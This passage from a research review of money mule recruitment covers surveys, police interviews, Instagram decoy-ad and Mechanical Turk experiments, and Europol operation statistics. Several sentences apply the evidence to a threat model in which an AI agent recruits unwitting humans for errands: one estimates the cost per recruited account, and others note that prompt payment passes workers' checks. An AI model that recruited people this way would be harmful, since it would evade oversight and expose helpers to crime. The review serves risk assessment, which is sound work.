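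Bekkers, Spithoven and colleagues found in *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime* that recruiters were more likely to have approached young men and people in large Dutch cities. The pattern differed between online and offline approaches, and recruiters on social media seemed less selective about whom they contacted.

### How many people recruiters approach

Exploratory Dutch research estimates that up to 9% of young people have been approached by recruiters. A Belgian survey for Febelfin, the banks' association, put the figure at 7%. The white paper reports 57.5% among the Lancaster students, but this figure deserves much less weight because only about 45 students, all at one university, took part in the surveys.

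A British poll suggests that recruiters are more likely to reach people who have recently been victims of crime. In February 2024, Ipsos surveyed 2,114 people from its randomly recruited panel. Among those who had suffered fraud or cybercrime in the past year, 10% had also been asked directly to receive money into their account, compared with 4% of the others. Criminals may seek out people who have fallen for a scam before, or these people may spend more time where criminals look for targets.

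Far fewer people say they acted as mules. In Bekkers's survey of young people in the Netherlands, less than 1% of respondents admitted to it. The true figure could be higher, since some people won't admit to a crime even in a survey. Respondents knew little about the risks, and some found it normal for recruiters to approach them and acceptable for others to use their account.

This last finding is hard to classify as either knowing or not knowing. A teenager who thinks that lending out a bank card is normal understands that somebody else will use the account, but he may not know that the money is stolen or that the bank will hold him responsible. In VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025), Bekkers, whose doctoral research included a survey of more than 3,000 young people, says that young people often join not knowingly but because of social pressure, ignorance or threats. Of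 these three, only ignorance makes someone unwitting, since a person who gives in to a threat may know exactly what the recruiter wants.

Other Dutch experts describe a similar mixture, according to The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Towards intervention against money mules*. They see no single type of mule, and think people take part mainly for quick money, for status, or because they believe deceptive stories.

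### What Dutch mules told the police

Unlike Ipsos, Leukfeldt and Kleemans had statements from people who had not volunteered to talk about muling. Their 14 investigations, from 2004 to 2014, included police interviews with 211 mules. Sixty-nine refused to comment, 30 said they were innocent, and 112 admitted helping to cash stolen money.

Many of these 112 had known roughly what they were doing. Thirty-one said they wanted easy money. Twenty-six came from circles where this kind of fraud was normal, and one told the police that everybody in the Netherlands was involved. Fifteen admired the criminals' cars and clothes, and seven had volunteered without waiting for a recruiter. Five said they had refused at first but gave in after repeated requests. Some mules gave more than one reason.

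Another thirty of the 112 said they had thought the transfers were legitimate. Their stories resemble those of Andrea and Suzanne. An acquaintance from a former job at McDonald's told one of them that he had lost his identity papers, could not get a new bank card, and needed somewhere for his uncle in Turkey to send €5,000. The mule asked to speak to the uncle, who confirmed the story over the phone. Like Suzanne, the mule had checked that a person existed without learning where the money came from.

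Leukfeldt and Kleemans treat such statements as neutralization and list them under excuses, together with claims that the crime had no victims or that the victims were to blame. Jeffreson and colleagues accept much the same statement as evidence that a person was unwitting. Part of the disagreement over how many mules are unwitting therefore comes from how researchers classify the sentence "I thought it was legal". As Leukfeldt and Kleemans acknowledge, the statement alone doesn't show whether the speaker is telling the truth. The police cross-examined suspects and checked some answers, but the researchers had to take statements about motives at face value.

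The closest Dutch parallel to a job listing came from the one network that recruited by email. It promised a salary of $2,000 for work at a financial company. When a police officer applied, the company sent a contract to sign, then asked for bank details and transfer limits. It next emailed to announce a payment of €9,447. The officer was to keep €473 and send the rest to two people in Russia.

All thirteen mules who blamed the victims had been recruited through this kind of email. One said the companies that lost the money must have had bad security. He clearly knew the money was stolen by the time he said this in a police interview, but we can't tell from his answer what he believed when he signed the contract.

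### How many were really unwitting

People who write about mules often assume that most know nothing about the crime. Florêncio and Herley call mules "unwitting accomplices" in the summary of their 2010 paper, without giving a count. Two practitioners disagree about the trend, and neither gives figures. Andy McDonald, a former head of the Metropolitan Police fraud squad, writes in his foreword to the white paper that many mules today are more aware of the crime but regard it as fairly low-level. A bank employee told Ipsos that the bank was finding more unwitting mules, perhaps because the scams had become more convincing.

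Large datasets are little help in establishing what recruits knew. *A preliminary profiling of internet money mules* (Aston, McCombie and colleagues, 2009) examined 660 confirmed incidents at a major Australian bank in 2007 and found that mules were disproportionately male, especially among older people. But it worked from age, gender and postcode, which can't show what anyone knew. The white paper's figures on 72,000 British mules, from the credit reference company Experian, cover ages, incomes and credit records, which can't show this either.

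Mules also have good reasons to claim ignorance. Ignorance is often a defence to a charge of money laundering, although a German court can convict someone for recklessness, as the case of the young Syrian in Rottenburg shows. It can also affect who offers help. A support worker told Ipsos about a client who had met a romance fraudster and went on moving money after a warning from the bank. The organisation could support only victims, so it had to stop helping because the client now knew what they were doing.

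Bank staff told Ipsos that they judge whether a mule was witting partly by behaviour. Unwitting mules tend to answer questions and send screenshots of their conversations with the recruiter, while those the bank presumes witting stay silent or keep changing their story. Behaviour is a reasonable clue but an unreliable test, because a frightened teenager may ignore a bank's letters as a career criminal would. Rich told Kingston and colleagues that he hid his bank's letters in his bed because he was afraid his father would find out.

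The nine Ipsos interviews can't show what percentage of mules were witting either, because people who had moved money knowingly had more reason to stay away and Ipsos turned away anyone facing prosecution. Jeffreson and colleagues suggest that the charity donation appealed more to unwitting mules, who wanted to warn others, than to witting ones.

"Unwitting" is a generous label for some of the nine. Jeffreson and colleagues use it because none of the nine knew that what they did counted as muling, but the FBI's definition of a witting mule includes people who ignore obvious warning signs. Claire kept £2,000 from each transfer of about £15,000 and never asked how her friend knew the person giving her instructions. Rachel saw that giving out her bank details was risky but did it because she needed money. A stricter researcher could call both witting. Adam, whom Kingston and colleagues interviewed,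 falls in between. He asked where the money came from, was told it came from offshore accounts, and "didn't believe it was laundering as such", though looking back he said the red flags were there.

Of the sources here, only the Dutch police interviews allow even a rough calculation. The result depends on whom we believe and what we assume about the suspects who said nothing.

| Assumption | Unwitting mules |
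|---|---|
| Only the 30 who thought the transfers were legitimate did not know; everyone else did | 30 of 211 (14%) |
| The same 30, counted only among those who admitted helping | 30 of 112 (27%) |
| The 30 who claimed innocence also did not know; leave out those who refused to comment | 60 of 142 (42%) |
| Everyone who claimed innocence or refused to comment did not know | 129 of 211 (61%) |

The true share of unwitting mules could be lower than 14%, since some of the 30 who claimed ignorance may have lied. They would be a majority only if every claim of ignorance was true and most of the silent suspects also knew nothing, so the claim that most mules are unwitting looks doubtful for this group. The numbers support only a range from about one in seven to three in five, with the lower half more likely.

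That range describes people whom Dutch networks recruited mainly in person, often by asking outright for a bank card. The share who did not know is probably higher among people who answer fake job advertisements, because the recruiter invents the job to hide the crime. But nobody has published a comparable count for them, and the British interviews add only four people: Linda, Josh, Kathryn and Adam. Adam replied to a social media post about making money quickly and heard about a job only afterwards. Kathryn's case looks more like the task scams that rob applicants, since the company let her withdraw money once and then kept the £40,000 she had borrowed. Linda and Josh both began without knowing. Josh realised something was wrong when the stock he was expecting never came, whereas Linda's translations arrived as promised.

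## Experiments on who answers a suspicious offer

Interviews with mules can't show how many people respond to recruitment offers, because they leave out everyone who saw one and ignored it. Bekkers and colleagues measured the response in the winter of 2021–22 by placing decoy advertisements on Instagram, modelled on the ones real recruiters post.

### Decoy advertisements on Instagram

Every decoy advertisement opened with "Earn money with your bankcard? Click here!", written in the clumsy style that recruiters use. Only the next sentence varied. One version promised a few thousand euros soon, another said that others had done it before, and the last said that it was completely legal. Anyone who pressed the "Contact us" button reached a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign.

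The researchers aimed the advertisements at users aged 18 to 25 in six Dutch municipalities. Facebook's advertising tool cannot assign individual users at random, so the researchers randomly assigned postcodes to six groups. Each group could see one of the three advertisements in either the feed (the main stream of posts) or Stories, where posts disappear after 24 hours.

They ran this design twice, for 19 days each time. In the December campaign, they set the tool to reach as many people as possible, and each person saw the advertisement once. In the February campaign, they set it to collect clicks, and the same person could see the advertisement repeatedly. The potential reach over both campaigns was about 120,000 people, and Instagram estimates that 92,963 saw an advertisement.

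| Last sentence | Placement | Clicked, December (reach) | Clicked, February (clicks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will soon have a few thousand" | Feed | 0.23% | 1.73% |
| "You will soon have a few thousand" | Stories | 0.38% | 2.93% |
| "Others did it before you" | Feed | 0.19% | 1.24% |
| "Others did it before you" | Stories | 0.14% | 1.98% |
| "It is completely legal" | Feed | 0.23% | 2.24% |
| "It is completely legal" | Stories | 0.32% | 2.03% |
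| All advertisements | Both | 0.25% (136 of 55,160) | 2.04% (770 of 37,803) |

Bekkers and colleagues summarise the result by saying that "up to three percent" of young users engaged. That figure is the highest of the twelve and comes from 182 people. Across both campaigns, about 1% clicked.

The February rate was eight times the December rate, but that increase exaggerates any change in young people's willingness, because the average user in February saw the advertisement more than four times. Per view, the February rate was only about twice as high. Instagram's algorithm may explain much of the remaining difference, because it learns who tends to click and shows them more advertisements. The researchers point out that a human recruiter who asks the same people repeatedly works in a similar way.

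In both campaigns, the promise of money and the claim of legality drew significantly more clicks than "Others did it before you", but did not differ significantly from each other. Bekkers and colleagues take the success of the legality claim as a sign that young people know little about muling. They may be right, but they tested no version without a closing sentence, so it is unclear whether the claim of legality attracted people or the mention of others put them off. The statistical tests also treat every user as a separate case, although the researchers assigned advertisements to whole postcodes, so the differences between advertisements are less certain than they look.

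Men were more likely than women to click in both campaigns. Most clicks came during the day, but the click rate was high between midnight and six in the morning. The researchers suggest that a small group was deliberately looking for ways to earn money at night. This is a guess, since Instagram showed the advertisements to people who had not searched for them. For the hourly figures, the researchers also had to use a less accurate count that includes every kind of click.

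Bekkers's doctoral work does not seem to add a second experiment of this kind. VU Amsterdam lists "an online experiment" among his methods, and the summary of his dissertation, *Recruiting money mules*, mentions "online field experiments". Both descriptions fit the two Instagram campaigns, and he appears to have published no other experiment on recruitment, so we should count the dissertation and the campaigns as one piece of evidence.

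### What a click shows

Bekkers and colleagues assume that people who clicked were interested in earning money with their bank cards, but acknowledge that they can't be sure. Some may have clicked by accident or to see who was behind such an odd advertisement. Some clicks may also have come from bots, although Instagram tries to block them.

A person who clicked had also agreed to very little. A real recruiter would still have had to explain the arrangement and get the card, and some people would have dropped out. The other 98% or 99% didn't necessarily refuse, since many probably scrolled past without reading.

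We also can't tell from a click what the person understood. The advertisement openly mentions a bank card, as many real recruiters do, but not where the money comes from. Someone who clicked on "It is completely legal" may have believed it, or may have recognised the offer for what it was and liked having an excuse.

### From clicks to accounts: a worked example

In this invented example, a recruiter's advertisement reaches 100,000 people. The click rates are rounded from the experiment. Nobody has measured how many of the people who click then hand over an account, so the table shows results for three assumed values.

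| Share of clickers who hand over an account | If 0.25% click (250 people) | If 2% click (2,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 or 3 accounts | 20 accounts |
| 10% | 25 accounts | 200 accounts |
| 50% | 125 accounts | 1,000 accounts |

The result ranges from two or three accounts to 1,000. It varies by a factor of eight with the click rate and by a factor of 50 with the unknown last step, so the experiment leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved.

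The Dutch survey in which less than 1% admitted having been a mule gives a rough idea of how many people agree at the last step. *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, by Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues, reports that recruiters had approached almost 10% of the respondents. If every mule was first approached by a recruiter, fewer than about one in ten of those approached agreed. But the survey probably undercounts mules, and it includes people whom a classmate or acquaintance approached in person. People who click on an advertisement have also already shown some interest, unlike many of those approached. So 10% is a reasonable middle value for the share who agree, though the evidence for it is weak.

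The cost would not stop a recruiter who expects to move several thousand euros through an account. The February campaign cost €5.95 per click, so an account would cost about €60 if one in ten people who clicked handed one over, and about €600 if only one in a hundred did. The December campaign cost more per click, about €12 based on its totals, although the article gives €0.08.

Two or three accounts would be far too few for a fraud network that needs hundreds of mules, but a single recruit would be enough for an AI agent that needs help with one errand.

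### Paying strangers to run an unknown program

The decoys asked openly for the use of a bank card and recorded only whether people clicked. A much older experiment, *It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011), hid the purpose of its task and recorded whether people did it. It offered the work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs, usually for a few cents.

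The researchers advertised a chance to "get paid to do nothing", with pay as low as one cent. They asked workers who accepted to download a program, run it for an hour and submit the code it displayed at the end, but didn't tell them what the program did. It was a timer that also reported some information about the computer, such as which other programs were running. If it had been malicious, a criminal could have used the workers' computers to attack other people without the workers knowing.

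The researchers posted the task in five successive weeks from September 2010 and raised the pay each time.

| Pay | Viewed the task | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% |

The last column may be too low, because the researchers counted a program as run only if it managed to contact their server.

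Of the 513 workers who completed a survey afterwards, around 70% understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous, though all of them had just done it. Those who had earned 50 cents or a dollar rated the danger higher on average (2.92 on a five-point scale) than those who had earned ten cents or less (2.43). Better pay seems to have attracted more cautious people, who also kept their computers more up to date. Better-paid workers also did more careful work. At one cent, 46.5% of the codes submitted were invalid, compared with 14.8% at a dollar.

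Few people took precautions. At least 17 of the 965 who ran the program did so inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can keep a harmful program away from the real one. Even they may have done so for another reason, such as needing Windows for the task on a Mac.

Some workers did check the offer. On forums where Mechanical Turk workers compare employers, users rated the task as legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software had not flagged it, but neither shows that a program is safe. One user wrongly thought the program was scanning his computer's network connections, and accepted that given the pay. An AI agent that pays its helpers promptly would pass the same check, whatever the errand's purpose.

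The increase may not be entirely due to money, because the pay rose week by week and the forum posts had more time to reassure people before the task paid a dollar. Some workers may also have trusted a university rather than ignored a danger. They clicked through a consent form for a research study, and the name of the invented project included "CMU", which suggests Carnegie Mellon University. However, Christin and colleagues made sure that nothing confirmed the connection, and a criminal could have used the same disguise.

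These percentages aren't directly comparable with the Instagram click rates. The Instagram rates are based on everyone who saw an advertisement while doing something else, whereas Christin and colleagues' percentages are based on people who were looking for paid tasks and had opened this one. An AI agent that posts on a jobs website would also find people looking for work, so the older experiment is the better guide in this respect. It is a poor guide in another, because letting a program run for an hour takes less effort than collecting a parcel and doesn't involve going anywhere.

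### Later tests with online workers

Nobody seems to have repeated this test with today's gig workers. The closest later experiments tested instead whether workers will do something harmful when asked. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) used one online task to hire people to attack another, and roughly one third were willing.

In *Crowdsourcing and Ethics*, Harris and Srinivasan surveyed online workers, who said they were reluctant to do unethical tasks, and then ran an experiment on what might persuade them to violate someone's privacy. A survey alone would be a weak basis for predicting what people do, because most of the workers whom Christin and colleagues surveyed also gave the sensible answer about unknown programs.

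Lasecki and colleagues' finding that a third of workers accepted a suspicious offer suggests that an AI recruiter would not always need to deceive people. It probably doesn't show how many would take a risk in the physical world, where they might have to show their face or give an address.

A more recent study shows how easily a stranger can hire people for harmless work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tested whether workers follow an AI's advice less when an evaluator can see them doing so. In July 2025, the researcher posted a 30-minute job sorting images for $10 on Upwork, a large marketplace for freelancers, under the company name BuildingAI. Within two weeks, 450 workers took the job. They learned about the research only afterwards, and just one withdrew their data.

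Finding 450 people this way was quick and cost only $4,500 in basic pay. But the company had a website and the work was what it appeared to be, so the workers had no reason to refuse. A useful new experiment would keep this setting, vary how strange the errand was, and explain the experiment to participants before anyone came to harm. It would also need to record how many people read the offer and turned it down.

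### Whether warnings reduce willingness

Christin and colleagues tested whether a warning would deter people from running a downloaded program. Half of the downloads requested administrator access, which gives a program control over the whole computer. On newer versions of Windows, this triggered a box where the user could allow or refuse the request. Requesting access made no significant difference to how many people ran the program. The test is somewhat imprecise, because some users may have switched such warnings off and those on Windows XP never got one. Anyone who installs software regularly has also seen that box many times for harmless programs.

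*The Effectiveness of Money Laundering Awareness Education Programs* (Vedamanikam, 2024) is the most direct attempt to test whether training helps keep people from becoming money mules. Vedamanikam studied 1,018 students at public universities in Malaysia. One group attended an awareness session and a control group did not. Questionnaires measured what the students knew and how they judged job offers. Vedamanikam reports significant relationships between knowing about money laundering, recognising criminal intentions, thinking rationally about an offer and accepting a job, and concludes that education can reduce the risk.

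This is encouraging, but a link between knowledge and questionnaire answers does not show a change in behaviour. A student who has just attended a session on money mules knows which answer the researcher hopes for. The same student might respond differently three months later, when they are short of rent and see an advertisement that does not use the word "mule".

Evidence on actual losses is less encouraging, though it concerns fraud victims, not mules. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* examines a mass message that a large Danish bank sent to customers over 40. The researchers compared customers in several ways and found no significant effect on fraud.

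The wording of an online advertisement may affect how many people click on it. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon ran advertisements warning people who might be tempted to carry out DDoS attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Messages with a social appeal drew more clicks than traditional threats of punishment. As with the mule decoys, the researchers measured clicks, so we don't know whether anyone gave up an attack.

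Bekkers told VU Amsterdam that campaigns can make young people more aware of the consequences and the chance of getting caught. He and his colleagues recommend Instagram as a cheap way to reach those at risk, but acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether such advertising prevents muling. The Hague University of Applied Sciences, describing its pilot project in Haarlem, says it is unclear whether anyone can stop people from lending out their accounts. No randomised trial appears to have tested a warning to potential mules.

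The British interviews suggest why a general warning might fail. The bank's warning to Kathryn didn't match what she thought she was doing, whereas the survey questions that alerted Linda did. A bank can describe mule jobs as recruits see them because recruiters keep reusing the same script, but nobody could yet do that for an errand that an AI agent has just made up.

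## What police operations against mules have recorded

The European Money Mule Action, the largest international police operation against money mules, combines arrests with a public warning campaign. Europol (the EU's police agency), Eurojust (which helps prosecutors in different countries work together) and the European Banking Federation set it up in 2016. In nine editions up to 2023, police identified about 49,000 mules, assuming they counted nobody twice. Researchers have interviewed only a tiny fraction of that number, but the police totals don't show how many mules knew what they were doing.

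### From a bank's report to an arrest

Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021) explains that banks and payment companies report suspicious transfers to their national police, who can also ask a bank to check what it knows about possible mules. The police in each country then decide how to handle each person, which may mean questioning or arresting them or searching a house. Europol compares information from different countries to find mules who work for the same network. When the operation ends, the partners publish the totals and start the year's #DontBeAMule campaign.

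In the invented example, Ellen's bank would report the $6,000 transfer and the police would go to Tom. The European Banking Federation's *More than 650 banks support global action against money laundering* (2019) warns that police look first for the person whose name is on the account. Tom's bank can see that he sent the money to Carla, so the police could find her next, but they would need more than bank records to find the recruiter.

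The first edition lasted five days in February 2016. Police identified nearly 700 mules, interviewed 198 people and arrested 81, according to Wired-Gov's *Europe-wide action targets money mule schemes* (2016). The second took place that November, and Reuters' *Police arrest 178 in Europe-wide money laundering crackdown* reports some 580 mules and 380 interviews. The Spanish banking association AEB writes in *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week* (2017) that police began to pursue recruiters as well in 2017.

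The operation then lengthened from a week to about three months, starting with the edition reported in Eurojust's *Over 1 500 money mules identified in worldwide money laundering sting* (2018). The number of participating banks also rose, though not steadily. AEB counts 257 banks and other private partners in 2017. The European Banking Federation's *422 arrested and 4,031 money mules identified in global crackdown* (2020) reports more than 500 banks and financial institutions, and Europol reports around 400 for 2021. The number then reached about 1,800 in Europol's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and 2,822 in the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, which covers 2023.

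| Year | Length | Countries | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Mules per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 week | 26 | 766 | 59 | 159 | 13 |
| 2018 | 3 months | 30 | 1,504 | 140 | 168 | 11 |
| 2019 | 3 months | 31 | 3,833 | 386 | 228 (recruiters) | 10 |
| 2020 | 3 months | 26 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 | 18 |
| 2021 | 2½ months | 27 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 57 |
| 2022 | 2½ months | 25 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 39 |
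| 2023 | Phases in June, October and November | 26 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 23 |

Europol and its partners do not appear to have published totals for any year after 2023. They have usually announced results in late November or early December, so those for 2026 would not be due yet.

Eurojust (2025) announced in April that Romanian authorities, working with French and British ones, had taken down a group that recruited hundreds of mules to launder the proceeds of fake business emails. The authorities took measures against 13 suspects in Romania, and police arrested seven in the UK.

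### What happened to the mules whom police identified

Most of the mules were not arrested, at least while the operation lasted. In 2018, 2020, 2021 and 2023, the number of arrests was about a tenth of the number of mules, but it was 21% in 2017 and 28% in 2022.

Even these percentages may be too high, because some of the people arrested were probably recruiters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Arrest 1800 in Major Money Laundering Crackdown* points out that the 2021 results don't make clear who was arrested. Eurojust's 2018 announcement says in its summary that police identified 140 organisers, but later says that police arrested them. The only arrests reported in the 2019 announcement are of 228 recruiters. For 2020, The Brussels Times' *Worldwide crackdown on money laundering ‘mules’* counts the 227 recruiters among the 422 arrests, although the press release lists them separately. If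 the newspaper is right, police arrested 195 mules that year, or about one in twenty.

An arrest doesn't establish guilt. The headline about 2023 mentions jail time, but the figure of 1,013 is for arrests, and the announcements from 2017 onwards give no totals for convictions. They often call mules unwitting without saying how many were. *Operazione alto Impatto “EMMA 5” contro i money mules*, from Italy's national police, the Polizia di Stato, describes some mules as knowing participants who belong to a criminal organisation or need money, and others as unknowing people attracted by false job offers. It doesn't say how many of the 170 mules the Italian police identified in 2019 belonged to each group.

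The operation therefore can't show whether the share of unwitting mules is closer to one in seven or three in five. Police forces could probably make a better estimate from their interview records, as the Dutch investigations showed.

### Mules per recruiter

The number of mules police recorded for each recruiter rose from 13 in 2017 to 57 in 2021, then fell to 23 in 2023. This ratio depends as much on whom the police find as on how criminals organise themselves. It therefore doesn't show how many people one human recruiter can handle, which would be a baseline for comparison with an AI agent.

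Suppose ten networks each have one recruiter and 40 mules, and these numbers stay the same from year to year. If banks report 100 of the 400 mules and police trace four of the ten recruiters, the recorded ratio is 25 mules per recruiter. If banks report 200 mules the next year and police again trace four recruiters, the recorded ratio doubles to 50. If banks instead report 100 mules again, but police spend that year tracing phones and find eight recruiters, it drops to 12.5.

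The real totals show changes like these. Between 2020 and 2021, the number of mules rose more than fourfold while the number of recruiters rose by less than half. Between 2022 and 2023, police found 23% more mules but more than twice as many recruiters, so the ratio of mules to recruiters fell. It is much more likely that police got better at finding recruiters, or looked harder for them, than that networks shrank by 40% in a year.

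Recruiters who stay hidden make the ratio of mules to recruiters too high, while mules whom no bank reports make it too low. The mules and recruiters in a year's totals also may not belong to the same networks. Some people fit both categories, since experienced mules may recruit others, and the announcements don't explain how police counted such people.

Individual investigations are a better guide to the size of a network. Bekkers describes Dutch networks with up to a dozen core suspects and sometimes hundreds of mules. This is broadly consistent with the Romanian case, where 20 suspects faced arrest or other measures. Tens of mules per organiser therefore seems plausible. But not every core suspect recruits, so these cases don't show how many mules one recruiter can manage.

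### Why the totals don't show whether muling fell

The number of mules more than halved between 2021 and 2022, but it has increased since 2017. These changes don't reliably show either success against mules or a growing threat.

Longer operations explain part of the early growth, since police can find more mules in three months than in a week. The participating countries also changed. Germany, the EU's most populous country, took part in 2021 but is not listed for 2020, 2022 or 2023. Belgium and Finland also dropped out after 2021. The announcements don't break the totals down by country, so we can't tell how much of the peak came from Germany.

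Neither the number of participating banks nor the number of fraudulent transactions they reported explains the 2021 peak. Police identified 18,351 mules that year, when only about 400 banks took part and reported 7,000 transactions. In 2018, banks reported 26,376 transactions, but police identified only 1,504 mules.

| Year | Fraudulent transactions reported | Transactions per mule |
|---|---|---|
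| 2017 | 1,719 | 2.2 |
| 2018 | 26,376 | 17.5 |
| 2019 | 7,520 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | 4,942 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 7,000 | 0.4 |
| 2022 | 4,089 | 0.5 |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 1.0 |

The number of transactions per mule could vary somewhat, since one transaction can involve several mules and one mule can carry out many transactions. But a drop from 17.5 to 0.4 in three years suggests that the police or the banks changed what they were counting. For instance, some countries may have added mules from existing investigations to the total without adding their transactions. The announcements don't explain the change.

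Italy's own figures are more consistent, rising every year from 2019 to 2023. The Italian police identified 170 mules in 2019. Polizia di Stato's *Operazione alto impatto della Polizia Postale in 26 paesi* reports 257 for 2020, its *EMMA 7* reports 356 for 2021, and its *Operazione "Emma 8"* reports 653 for 2022. For 2023, Polizia di Stato reports 879. The Italian count rose by 83% in 2022, the same year that the international total more than halved.

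Italy also recorded between two and just over three fraudulent transactions per mule in each of these years. In 2023, it reported 2,729 of the operation's 10,736 transactions (25%) but only 8% of the mules. The other countries together reported fewer transactions than mules. Italian police probably counted differently from police elsewhere.

Even the Italian series doesn't prove that muling increased. Banks may have reported more of it, or the police may have assigned more officers. They used 210 officers to find the 170 mules identified in 2019, which gives some idea of how much the count depends on police effort.

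The totals also cover a small part of the problem. UK banks identified over 39,000 suspected mule accounts in 2022, or roughly 8,000 every two and a half months on average. Police in 25 countries, including the UK, identified 8,755 mules in an operation of that length. The bank figures count accounts rather than people, and some of the banks' suspicions will have been wrong, but police clearly did not reach most of the people banks suspected.

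The operation prevents only a small share of money laundering. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Arrests 1000 Suspected Money Mules* compares the nearly €32 million in losses that the operation prevented in 2023 with an official estimate of at least £100 billion laundered each year through the UK or its companies. The comparison is harsh because much of that money never passes through mules. But €32 million is only about 0.3% of the £10 billion that the National Crime Agency estimates mules launder each year in the UK alone. Arrests may also deter people from becoming mules, which these totals can't measure.

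### Warnings to the public

The #DontBeAMule campaign tells people how recruiters work, how to recognise an offer and what to do if they receive one. The partners offered the material in 19 languages in 2017 and in 26 by 2022. Their announcements don't report how many people saw the campaign or whether viewers were less likely to become mules.

The 2022 announcement includes three questions about whether readers have ever been asked to transfer money by an online friend or love interest, by someone offering easy money, or by someone who says they can't use their own account. These questions fit several of the British mules whom Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed, such as Claire and Andrea, who were helping people they knew. But none of the questions is about a job, so Linda, the translator, could have answered no to all three.

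By March 2024, the UK had taken part in the operation for years, but only 18% of people in the British poll about Aisha and Harry, which Jeffreson and colleagues cite, recognised the conduct in all three of its stories as illegal. This included 12% of those aged 16 to 24 and 27% of those aged 55 to 75. In the third story, which people found hardest, "Olivia" sees an offer on social media and gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission. Thirty-seven percent thought this was illegal and 36% thought it was legal.

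The poll result is discouraging after years of campaigns to make people familiar with muling, but it doesn't show whether #DontBeAMule worked, because nobody asked the same questions before that campaign began or checked which respondents had seen it. Even fewer people might have recognised the stories without the campaign.

The professionals interviewed by Jeffreson and colleagues described British awareness work as fragmented. Banks run their own campaigns, and some police forces have officers who specialise in muling while others know little about it. One officer had written a presentation with notes so that a colleague who knew nothing about the subject could give it in a school.

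The officers also disagreed with the emphasis on punishment. The European announcements mention prison, although they also warn that a mule may never get a mortgage. One British officer said that young people worry less about a criminal record than about being refused finance for the latest phone. Others said that university students became less willing to take part after hearing that the money might come from human trafficking. These are useful suggestions for a campaign, but they are based on officers' impressions of their audiences, not on a test.

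### Cease and desist notices

British police can also give an individual a cease and desist notice, which states that police believe the person has moved criminal money, orders them to stop, and warns that they may be prosecuted if they do it again. Police may ask the person to sign it as a record. According to Jeffreson and colleagues, officers usually reserve these notices for first-time fraud or economic crime offenders, and consider them especially suitable for unwitting or vulnerable mules.

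Compliance is voluntary, but ignoring the notice can lead to arrest. The notice is unlikely to appear on a basic or standard criminal record check, but it may appear on the enhanced checks that employers use for more sensitive jobs. A notice therefore has much milder consequences for a mule than a conviction would.

The main advantage of a notice is that police can issue it without establishing what the person knew. One officer explained that they may be sure someone moved criminal money but unsure how responsible that person is. The notice then makes any further offence easier to judge. If Tom receives one in May and forwards another stranger's payment in July, he can hardly claim ignorance.

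Police officers told Jeffreson and colleagues that the notices work well for people who have made only one or a few transfers. The researchers say that confirming this would require a comprehensive evaluation, and none of the nine mules they interviewed had received a notice. Muling often ends after a single transfer without any notice, so the officers may somewhat overestimate the notices' effect.

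A fair test would compare people who received a notice with similar people who did not. That might be possible in Britain, because forces use the notices unevenly, depending on whether an active operation is promoting them. But a force that sends many notices is probably also looking harder for mules, so it might catch more repeat offenders even if the notices worked.

### Offenders or victims

The people who run these operations don't agree on whether mules are victims or offenders, and sometimes a single announcement contains both views. In 2021, Europol wrote about preventing criminals from exploiting "innocent bystanders", but also said that ignorance is no excuse and that mules are breaking the law. The campaign's advice was addressed to people who "become a victim" in 2017 and 2019, "become involved" in 2020, and "become a target" in 2022.

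Mules who do not know that the money is stolen often have a legal excuse, although ignorance of the law is rarely one. AEB's statement that mules commit a crime even if they act unwittingly is therefore too broad.

The British police officers whom Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed treat mules under 18 as victims of financial exploitation, along with adults who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as a disability. For other adults, they consider whether the person really understood what was happening. One officer called such a mule technically an offender "but you're also a victim as well". Support organisations more consistently described mules as victims of financial abuse. They reported helping people as victims, only for a bank to close the person's account or the police to bring charges.

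The choice of label also affects the statistics, because the same behaviour could add to the number of mules in one operation and to the number of victims in another. In 2026, The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* reported on a network that sent Ukrainian women to Spain, accompanied them while they opened bank accounts, and took them home soon afterwards. The network moved illegal profits through the accounts and took the women's refugee benefits. Investigators described the women as victims under the suspects' control, and police identified 55 victims. But the European Banking Federation's 2023 announcement about mule arrests calls Ukrainian refugees who opened accounts under pressure "unwitting accomplices".

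Treating mules as offenders gives those who have already moved money a reason to keep quiet. The European campaign advises them to stop and tell their bank and the police immediately, but the same announcements threaten them with prison. In the Ipsos survey, 3% of mules had faced arrest or a charge, and police had spoken to only another 8%. So mules will probably never hear from the police unless they report themselves, which means handing over the evidence. Professionals told Ipsos that people are reluctant to come forward because they might lose their bank account and don't know whether the police will see them as victims or offenders.

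Interviewees who contacted the police themselves found them helpful and informative, whereas one whom the police contacted after a bank froze the account called the experience traumatic. The police advised one mule on returning money to a recruiter who was making threats. But those who came forward included a victim of domestic abuse and someone who had stopped before completing a transfer, so the police might have responded differently to a person with a weaker excuse.

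Treating mules as victims would make reporting less risky for them, and the police might get more messages and phone numbers that lead to recruiters. It would also give witting mules a stronger reason to claim ignorance. Recruiters could truthfully tell people that nothing would happen to them the first time, which is close to what some already promise. Jeffreson and colleagues had too little data to say whether police and banks treat witting and unwitting mules differently, and they did not measure which approach leads more people to report.

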